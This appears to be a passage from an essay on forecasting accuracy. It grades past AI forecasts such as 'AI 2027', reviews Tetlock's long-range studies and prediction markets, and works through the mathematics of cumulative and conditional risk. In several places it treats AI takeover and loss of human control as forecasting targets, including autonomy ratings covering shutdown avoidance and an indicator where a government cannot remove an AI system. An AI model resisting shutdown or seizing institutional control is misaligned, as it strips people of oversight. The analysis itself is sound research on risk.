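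Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. Members of the public who answered the same questions did worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

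Hoping to learn whose long-run views to trust, the institute compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with the same person's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried about the century as inaccurate ones. Whether skill lasts over decades is a separate question that requires older forecasts. More XPT questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

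### Forecasts made in 2025

People who follow AI closely did much better at predicting AI systems' test scores over a single year. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them readers of a newsletter on AI progress. This is the same mainly junior group that gave such early dates for human-level AI.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
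| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
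| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were good. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some respondents had expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on it. OpenAI's o3 model raised several test scores early in the survey period, so some respondents may have had better information than others.

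Revenue is more surprising, because even this enthusiastic group expected only about half of what the companies earned. The survey had given them an old figure for OpenAI, but tripling the correct starting total of about $6.4 billion, the fast end of what many respondents assumed, would still have produced only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. The XPT had similarly found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. People who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree completely about what those scores will lead to.

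LEAP's panel did worse than Epoch's respondents at predicting scores on FrontierMath. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, he predicted that the best model would score 32% on the test by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of his fellow panelists predicted. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

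Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the change didn't last. He had also misjudged how scores rise. On some tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and adds another two points will expect 6% next, when she should expect 8%, and the error soon becomes very large.

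Todd's review warrants some caution because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and a finding that everyone else underestimated AI progress favors that view. But he reports his own misses, and says his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The XPT forecasts on AI also underestimated progress.

Some forecasts from these years overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant models completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. Models fell far short of that, although the length of task they could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically.

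Experts haven't always underestimated AI progress. In 2016, 352 of them gave dates by which AI would have an even chance of reaching various milestones. When Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers about seven years later, six dates had been too early and six too late. AI fell outside the experts' 90% range only once, by failing to master the video game Angry Birds. The more recent errors may therefore come from a change in the speed of AI progress rather than a lasting tendency of experts to underestimate it. If so, people who adjust for those errors could overcorrect.

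### The Millennium Prize forecast

The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. LEAP's question stays open until the Clay Mathematics Institute reports a solution, which could take years, but the forecast can already be compared with the result.

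The event happened well before the deadline, so the 60% forecast would earn a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a coin toss. But a 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is only about 6% a year, and the solution came roughly one year in. If LEAP had asked for the chance within a year and the median expert had answered 6%, the score would have been 0.88. The distant deadline allowed the experts to score well even though they were very wrong about when the event would happen.

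Most other forecasters did no better. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a result of this kind was about 2054, but it came 21 months after the survey. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that nobody had solved. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

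A single event that forecasters considered 6% likely is weak evidence that they were wrong, since about one in 17 such events should happen. But AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, which makes the Navier–Stokes result hard to attribute to luck. The forecasters underestimated how quickly AI was improving at mathematics.

### Grading "AI 2027"

The scenario with the fastest progress has been one of the more accurate, though events have mostly come later than predicted. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the next few years almost month by month, ending with superintelligence at the end of 2027. They drew on comments from more than 100 readers and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. Their dates come largely from extrapolation.

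AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* sets out two methods for estimating when an AI would match a leading company's best programmer while working much faster and more cheaply. One extends METR's trend in task length. In its simplest form, if models can now complete tasks of length *L*₀, the programmer needs length *L*, and the length doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂(*L* / *L*₀)

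The other method starts from the date when AI should reach the top of RE-Bench and adds time for the gaps between that test and real work.

The formula depends on a subjective choice of *L*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo lowered *L* for full automation of coding from three-year tasks to one-year tasks because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That removes log₂3, or about 1.6, doublings. He estimates *d* at four months per doubling, so the date moves about six months closer. The forecast also depends on whether each doubling takes less time than the last, which people dispute strongly.

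In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the real world was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, based on the predictions that had numbers. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, at about a third of the predicted pace. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model had reached only 74.5%.

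Whether growth in task length was on schedule or well behind depends on the forecast used for comparison. Task length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The average score also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over types of prediction and got 58 to 66%, while treating every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explain why they prefer the lower figures, and they deserve credit for not leading with the higher ones.

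Stretching the scenario's calendar shows what these figures would mean if the pace stayed constant.

| Pace compared with "AI 2027" | Date of superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 100% (as written) | End of 2027 |
| 90% | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | End of 2028 |
| 65% | Mid-2029 |

There is no strong reason to expect a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and extended their adjusted range to mid-2030. By November, they worried instead that progress would speed up. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

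A pace below 100% is also less of a failure than it seems, because the scenario's authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but gave median dates somewhat later. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely year and still think AGI will probably come after it, since the later years combined are more probable. Readers who took the title to mean that AGI would probably arrive by 2027 expected it sooner than the authors did.

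### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

These grades all take test scores more or less at face value. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is the real mistake. In November 2026 he compared the forecasts with data on how AI performs in daily research work at OpenAI and Google, and found a very large gap.

Naam estimated METR task lengths from models' scores on ECI, an index that combines many tests. At an 80% success rate, his estimates were 33 times as long as the task lengths in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The original "AI 2027" figures were 111 and 114 times as long. For the best model of 1 September, the index implied tasks of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI, which was about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google, which was about nine minutes.

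Twelve minutes is short for systems that solve famous mathematical problems, partly because the standard is 80% success. The figures for OpenAI come from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed without help 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, so at a standard of about 50% the task length would be hours. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to running finished models.

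Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete, perhaps because the instructions contradict each other or the data no longer exist. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Naam lists this objection himself. He also acknowledges that ECI may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, might be far ahead of the other two. Some of the gap with "AI 2027" may come from the error in its published graph.

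Even so, Naam is probably right that the task lengths measured in METR's tests don't carry over to ordinary work. The tests need answers that a computer can check, which favours tidy problems. Naam credits METR with understanding this and working to improve its tests. The criticism most weakens the part of "AI 2027" that extends METR's trend to predict when AI will replace programmers.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing has less evidence behind it. OpenAI's internal task length rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, but that covers only four months at one company. Revenue suggests the opposite. "AI 2027" predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion. Customers evidently find these models useful, even if they have to check the work.

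### The shortage of evidence about society

Most scored forecasts are about what AI can do or what AI companies earn. The results differ for the few about wider effects. Epoch AI's respondents underestimated revenue, but they expected three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem as actually did. The State of AI Report found that its predictions about the technology and the companies building it had been more accurate than its predictions about dealmakers and governments. In May 2026 Altman said that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic impact. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then.

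Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, according to Todd. They deserve some credit for that, but the XPT's no-change rule would have produced the same forecast. Their success is little evidence of whether they would foresee a rapid change in the economy.

The closest thing to a scored forecast about loss of human control is a set of questions in the 2025 survey about how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. The median respondent gave a 65% chance that the company would raise its rating for autonomy, which covers abilities such as improving itself and avoiding shutdown. The chances were 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, so the average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before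 that question could be settled. The autonomy rating describes what a model can do in tests, so even the highest rating would not mean that banks and ministries using the model had lost the ability to switch it off.

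## What is known about accuracy ten or more years ahead

Most of the forecasts in the previous section came due within three years. Musk's prediction covers ten, and researchers have checked very few probability forecasts that long. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) quotes Tetlock's long-held view that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could "predict anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Tetlock has since found some evidence that they can, in answers he collected in 1988 and 1997.

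### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question about a slightly different list, and added 40 questions about whether a country would split or its borders would move. The last deadlines passed in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts.

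| Average Brier score | Experts | Non-experts | Same probability for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | About 0.13 |

The last column shows the error score from giving every question the same probability, set with hindsight to how often such changes happened. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was less than half that score, and the non-experts' was about a quarter below it. The experts also raised fewer false alarms. When they put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. On borders, the experts had no advantage.

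Accuracy also fell faster on borders. Each extra year added about 0.002 to the average Brier score for nuclear questions and 0.005 for borders, or about 0.04 and 0.10 between five years and 25. At 25 years the border forecasts scored about 0.15, better than the 0.17 earned by using the true frequency of change as the forecast for every question.

Averaging forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that forecasters have little special knowledge about events so far away, and that much of their disagreement is therefore random error, which averaging cancels out. This is a reason to prefer a panel's combined forecast to any one panelist's when the deadline is distant.

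The study has serious weaknesses, which its authors list. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear experts. Participants judged about one country a minute. They gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero, so the results don't distinguish someone who thought the chance was 4% from someone who thought it was one in a million. That difference could matter more than anything else in a forecast on a question like AI takeover.

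Tetlock and colleagues also picked subjects that they thought forecasters could plausibly predict. They wanted subjects that change slowly, in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and whose causes people already partly understood. Success on these subjects shows that long-range forecasting is sometimes possible, but it is weak evidence of how often.

The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. The proliferation experts gave it a 5% chance within ten years and the non-experts 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the experts would have averaged 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73, and the less worried group would have looked foolish. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so their different records offer no help in choosing between long-run views. (The XPT found no link of that kind either.)

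A person who dismisses a rare disaster will usually have the best record until the disaster happens. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, which is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If humans do lose control by 2036, forecasts of 10% and 1% would get similar Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.98, but the logarithmic penalty for the 1% forecast would be 4.6, twice the 2.3 for the 10% forecast.

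### Why AI may be harder than nuclear weapons

Nuclear experts in 1997 had half a century of history to study. They knew which countries had reactors, enrichment plants or abandoned weapons programmes, and could compare about twenty similar cases. People forecasting an AI takeover have no base rate, because humans have never lost control of an economy to machines.

AI capability also changes much faster than the subjects Tetlock chose, so small errors in a forecast grow much more over ten years. Suppose one forecaster thinks the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, and another thinks every five. Their forecasts for next spring would barely differ, but after ten years the first expects 30 doublings and the second 24, a 64-fold difference.

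Some questions about an AI takeover do resemble Tetlock's, however. One is whether a G20 country will pass a law that gives a machine-learning system authority over taxes, which would be a rare official act by one of roughly twenty governments. People who study public administration might forecast this fairly well. But their forecasts would assume that governments keep changing at their usual speed, and rapid improvement in AI could alter that.

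### How yearly risks add up

A 5% yearly risk adds up to 40% over ten years and 72% over 25, by the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. People find these cumulative risks hard to estimate by intuition. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years, and assumes the yearly risk is constant, should give it 36% within ten years and 67% within 25.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the 1988 and 1997 answers with this rule. People raised their probabilities for longer periods, but those who started at 10% or more mostly raised them too little, apparently staying close to their first number. The nuclear experts came closest to the rule and were also the more accurate group. A panelist who thinks carefully about AI in 2031 and then adds a bit for 2036 could easily make the same mistake.

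The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. Forecasters can relax the first assumption by using a different risk for each year:

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*_T)

If the risk of an AI takeover is 1% in the first year and rises by one point a year to 10% in the tenth, the chance of a takeover within the decade is about 43%. A constant yearly risk of 5.5%, the average, gives almost the same chance. But the chance of a takeover in the first five years is only 14% if the risk rises, against 25% if it is constant. Five years without a takeover would therefore be less reassuring if the risk was rising.

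Dropping the assumption of independence makes a bigger difference. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of losing control is either 10% every year or zero every year, and considers the two equally likely. Her estimate for the first year is 5%, the same as that of someone who is sure the yearly risk is 5%, but their estimates soon diverge after that.

| | Rate known to be 5% | Rate is either 10% or 0% |
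|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 40% | 33% |
| Chance within 25 years | 72% | 46% |
| Risk for the next year, after 10 quiet years | 5% | 2.6% |

The years are no longer independent, because each year without a takeover is evidence that the forecaster lives in the safe world. An uncertain risk describes AI takeover better than a known one does, since well-informed people disagree about whether there is much danger at all. Compounding the average of their yearly risk estimates therefore gives too high a total. The risk might also be rising, in which case early years without a takeover should change her mind only a little.

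### Why old technology forecasts teach so little

One way to learn how accurate ten-year forecasts are is to check predictions made decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, which makes grants based partly on long-range forecasts. He read the earlier retrospective studies, commissioned a new one and concluded that he could learn little of value from any of them. He gives seven reasons, of which the most basic are vague wording and missing data.

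| Year | Forecast | Difficulty for someone checking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Carbon dioxide reaches 380 parts per million by 2000 | None |
| 1977 | The average US car does 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 | None |
| 1980 | World population grows 55% from 1975 to 2000, reaching 6.35 billion | None |
| 1964 | Reliable weather forecasts are in use between 1972 and 1988 | How accurate is "reliable"? |
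| 1964 | Automation includes "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 | Does a machine count if it can pass IQ tests and do nothing else? |
| 1964 | A central data store with "wide access" is in use between 1971 and 1991 | Access for thousands of people, or billions? |
| 1967 | About 232 million Americans are aged 14 or over in 2000 | Two sources disagree, and one starts at age 15 |
| 1980 | 400 cities have passed a million people in 2000 | The sources have no figures for 2000 itself |

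The third obstacle is the lack of probabilities. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if she gave each one a 50% chance, but very overconfident if she gave each one 90%. Most old forecasts use words like "likely" or "possibly", or give no indication of confidence, and researchers can no longer find out what probabilities the forecasters had in mind.

The fourth obstacle is that there is usually no baseline to compare a forecast with. The 1980 population forecast came within a few per cent of the truth, but growth of 55% in 25 years is 1.8% a year, about the rate at the time. Anyone who assumed that rate would continue could have produced much the same figure. A record full of forecasts like this would show that some trends continue, but very little about the forecasters' skill.

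Forecasters also had little reason to be careful because, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range exercises had ever checked how the forecasts turned out. Even where one group did better than another, researchers rarely assigned methods at random, so they can't say what made the difference. Recent work has the same problem. *Predicting progress*, an account of a three-year tournament with 520 people, reports that those who recognised the limits of their own knowledge forecast global trends more accurately and revised their forecasts more often. Humility may make people more accurate, or both may come from something else, such as paying attention to the news.

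The last obstacle Muehlhauser describes is that results from short-range forecasts may not be relevant to the ten-year judgments that a grantmaker or a government has to make. Much of what people believe about superforecasters comes from Tetlock's best-known tournament, which mostly used questions that closed within one to six months.

The 25-year study came out after his review, which now has a note pointing readers to it. The study deals with the first four obstacles by using precise questions, outcomes that people can look up, probabilities, and simple rules for comparison. The other three obstacles remain because the experts, who answered anonymously at a rate of one country a minute, had no strong incentive to be right, expertise was not randomly assigned, and the relevance of nuclear weapons to AI is doubtful for the reasons above.

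Old predictions have at least become easier to check. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a public database that uses AI to find and grade tens of thousands of predictions made over many decades. The database ranks people by how often they were right, adjusting for those who made only a few predictions. Tabarrok was surprised to be ranked first, and he warns that some of the "predictions" seem to be remarks about current events. The archive could save researchers years of reading, but AI can't recover probabilities that forecasters never gave.

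### What a million shorter forecasts can show

Short-range forecasts, by contrast, are plentiful. *The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), is the largest study of them so far. It examined about a million settled forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered twelve subjects, from elections to technology, over periods from hours to years. Overall, they were very well calibrated.

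NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the probabilities were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life, when most of the relevant information was still to come. Accuracy improved later mainly because people got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, was impressed by how closely prediction markets' probabilities matched outcomes and wrote, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, was annoyed by the attention to calibration, since a well-calibrated market can still be uninformative. He compared prediction markets with other forecasts and found that they also did well on accuracy, and that only sports betting markets did comparably well.

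The platforms are well calibrated on average, but less so in some of the subjects that matter most here. They overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that the markets forecast infectious disease less accurately than very simple rules did. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a platform's overall calibration applies to a particular question.

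The result for technology may be consistent with the previous section, in which most forecasters expected too little of AI. Many technology questions are probably about whether a company will launch a product by a certain date, and companies are often late. Questions about test scores are instead about how good a model will be once it exists. It would be a mistake to lower every probability about AI because people overestimated the chance of technology events in general.

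Dickerson and colleagues suggest that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". That seems fair for periods up to a few years, but their data span only about a decade, so they can include few, if any, ten-year forecasts. A quarter of the way through a one-year question, only nine months remain, compared with seven and a half years for Musk's ten-year prediction. Nobody knows whether calibration would look as good that far ahead.

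Researchers also couldn't just add the longer questions as they close, because the ones that close early are mostly those where the event happened. Suppose a platform asks in 2026 whether each of 100 things will happen by 2036, and the true chance of each is 30%. By 2029, about ten of those questions may have closed with a "yes", but most of the others can't close with a "no" until 2036. A researcher who looked only at the closed questions in 2029 would find that events given a 30% chance had happened nearly every time, even though 30% was the correct forecast. This distortion is small for questions that last only a month.

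Most of the money in prediction markets also goes to short-term questions. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* reports that sports make up about 90% of trading on Kalshi, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% on Polymarket. These are shares of money traded, not of the number of questions, but they suggest that traders have little reason to study how countries will be governed in 2036.

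AI forecasters also have no track record over ten years or more. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, now thinks they are close to the best human forecasters. In August they held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition, but it lasted only a summer. Testing an ordinary model on old questions wouldn't show how accurate it is at long range, because a model asked to forecast from 1988 was trained on text describing the Soviet Union's collapse.

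### Why twenty questions can count as two

A million forecasts also provide less evidence than a million independent ones would, because many outcomes share a cause. A forecaster who is right about 18 of 20 AI questions may have made 18 good judgments, or she may have made one good guess about the speed of AI progress and based nearly all her answers on it.

Statisticians can estimate how much evidence is really there. Suppose the errors on *n* questions have the same variance *v*, and each pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

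*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With *m* independent questions it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Average correlation | 20 questions count as | 1,000 questions count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as two independent questions. Adding 980 more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI questions, and it surely varies. If it was 0.5 for the four AI questions that the XPT's participants got badly wrong, those four misses are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

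Comparing two forecasters on the same questions has the same problem, because one surprise in the pace of AI progress can decide the result. If progress speeds up, for example, the forecaster who expected faster progress will look better on every question.

Tetlock's nuclear forecasts have the same weakness. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries on the lists that became declared nuclear powers. Pakistan and North Korea were on both the 1988 and 1997 lists, so the three countries count as five cases. But Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's within weeks, so the evidence that experts could spot new nuclear powers comes from closer to two separate events. Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the experts' lead could be due to chance using 126 scores, one for each candidate and period. These scores are not independent, because a country that tests a bomb in year eight settles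 both the 10-year and 25-year questions. The lead is therefore less certain than the test implies.

Better evidence about takeover forecasts would come from questions whose outcomes have different causes. Whether a court upholds a ban on automated sentencing depends partly on judges and constitutions, while the price of AI chips depends on factories. The answers to fifty questions about fifty tax offices would all depend mostly on how good AI becomes. However well the questions are chosen, evidence about long-range forecasts is also limited because fewer than four separate decades have passed since Tetlock's first survey.

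### Forecasts that change what they predict

A widely read forecast about AI may affect what it predicts, because its readers may act on it. Nuclear proliferation experts, by contrast, could answer Tetlock's survey without affecting Pakistan. Election forecasts can also influence their readers. *Prediction markets and AI are creating a new loophole in election polling* (Zerahia, 2026) reports on a study which warns that platforms such as Polymarket can influence campaigns without being subject to the rules for polls. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Polymarket and Synthetic Simulations* argues that transparency rules should cover such forecasts too.

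A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. A finance minister who reads that AI will soon run neighbouring countries' tax offices may order a system early to avoid falling behind. If investors believe Musk's predictions, they may give AI companies the money to build more powerful models.

A warning can do the opposite. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if parliament does nothing and a 5% chance if it passes a law, and suppose the chance that it passes the law equals the published forecast *p*. The true chance of disaster is then

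0.05*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 − 0.35*p*

If people's response to a published forecast *p* changes the chance of the event to 0.4 − 0.35*p*, a forecast of 40% lowers the chance to 26%. Only a forecast of about 30% remains accurate after people respond. Sometimes no forecast does. If parliament always acts on forecasts of 25% or more and ignores lower ones, a forecast of at least 25% cuts the chance to 5%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 40%.

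If a warning leads to a law and the predicted harm doesn't occur, the warning will look false to anyone who checks only the outcome, although it may have helped prevent the harm. But a forecaster who warned of a danger that never existed can also claim that the warning worked.

People still argue about whether repairs prevented a computer disaster in the year 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little failed when the date changed. The programmers who did the work can credit the repairs, but sceptics point to countries that spent much less and also had few serious failures. That comparison is better evidence than the lack of failures in any one country, although the countries that spent little may have depended less on computers or bought software that others had already repaired.

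People who predict safety benefit in the same way. Suppose a sceptic gives loss of control a 1% chance, and it doesn't happen because alarmed governments required tests that caught a dangerous system. The sceptic will earn an almost perfect score, even though his opponents helped to prevent the loss of control.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving two probabilities in advance, one for what happens if governments act and one for what happens if they don't. They also have to define "act". The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 applies only if people don't deliberately slow development, and it is unclear whether one company's delay of a month would count. Only one of the two conditions will occur, so the other probability can't be scored. Comparing countries with different laws would help with questions about jobs or tax offices, but much less with questions about a powerful AI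 system that could spread across borders.

Musk has given no such pair of probabilities. If rival laboratories inspect each other's models, as he wants, and humans are still in control in 2036, he could credit the inspections without contradicting his prediction.

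## How forecasters work with predictions that cannot yet be checked

Forecasters can learn something about predictions for 2036 before then, because events in the next few years will fit some views better than others. Organisers have also found ways to reward careful answers before anyone knows the outcome.

### Early indicators

An early indicator is an event due soon to which rival views give different probabilities. Take a fast view, in which AI holds power over major institutions by 2036 and people can't take it back, and a slow view, in which people are still in charge. A forecaster considers them equally likely. She finds an event that has a 60% chance of happening by 2029 if the fast view is right and a 10% chance if the slow view is. If it happens, her probability for the fast view becomes

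(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86%

If the deadline passes without it, her probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31%

The forecaster gave the event a 35% chance, so she would be less surprised if it didn't happen than if it did. Her estimate therefore rises by 36 points if the event happens and falls by only 19 if it doesn't.

A sceptic who starts at 10% would go to 40% or 5% on the same evidence. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 60/10 gives 6 to 9, which is 40%.

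Impressive events can be useless for judging whether AI will take over. If people who expect a takeover and people who doubt it both give an 80% chance that AI will design a major new drug by 2029, the drug's arrival shouldn't change anyone's mind about who will govern in 2036. Much of the news about AI capability doesn't help settle the question either, because people who disagree about takeover often agree about capability, as the two sides of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk did. Both sides also have to write down their probabilities beforehand, or each can say afterwards that they expected the event.

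Here are three possible indicators for 2027 to 2030. The probabilities are examples, and people who hold either view should replace them with their own.

| Indicator | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Fast view if it happens | Fast view if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output per hour grows by more than 3.5% in both 2028 and 2029 | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| By the end of 2029, auditors in a G20 country put deliberately wrong AI recommendations in officials' files and report that officials approved more than half | 40% | 15% | 73% | 41% |
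| By the end of 2030, a G20 government announces that it will remove an AI system from a public service and later admits that it can't | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

Growth in output per hour would suggest that people had delegated a lot of work to AI, but it would not show who was making the decisions. Output per hour could also rise in a recession if firms lay off their least productive workers, so the forecaster should check that total output rose too.

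The audit tests who makes decisions in practice, which laws and official records can miss. If officials approved planted errors, that would show they had stopped reading the files. A high approval rate alone wouldn't, because the AI might nearly always be right. The lack of a report of such approvals is only weak evidence that officials still make the decisions, since audit offices may never run the test.

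If a government tried to withdraw an AI system from a service and failed, that would be the most direct sign of lost control, although only in that service. Governments already struggle to replace old software, so even forecasters who expect slow change have to give this outcome some chance.

If all three happened, multiplying their effects would raise the forecaster's estimate from 50% to about 99%. Her estimate should stay well below that, because a single leap in AI capability could make all three more likely.

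### Why a conditional forecast does not show cause

Governments would like to know how much a policy would change the risk, but conditional forecasts can mislead them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives an example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The right answer could be yes even if the Democrats would do the economy no harm. Voters might elect them because the economy was already bad under a Republican president, and it might stay bad for another year.

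*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths in places with a mandate, because governments tend to impose one when many people are dying.

A law on AI could follow the same pattern. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and parliament has an 80% chance of passing a strict testing law if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is fairly safe.

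| | Chance of losing control without the law | Chance with the law |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 30% | 20% |
| AI is fairly safe | 3% | 2% |

The law cuts the risk by a third in either case. But parliament mostly passes it when AI is dangerous, so accurate conditional forecasts would be

with the law: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

without the law: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.4%

A minister who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the law doubles the risk.

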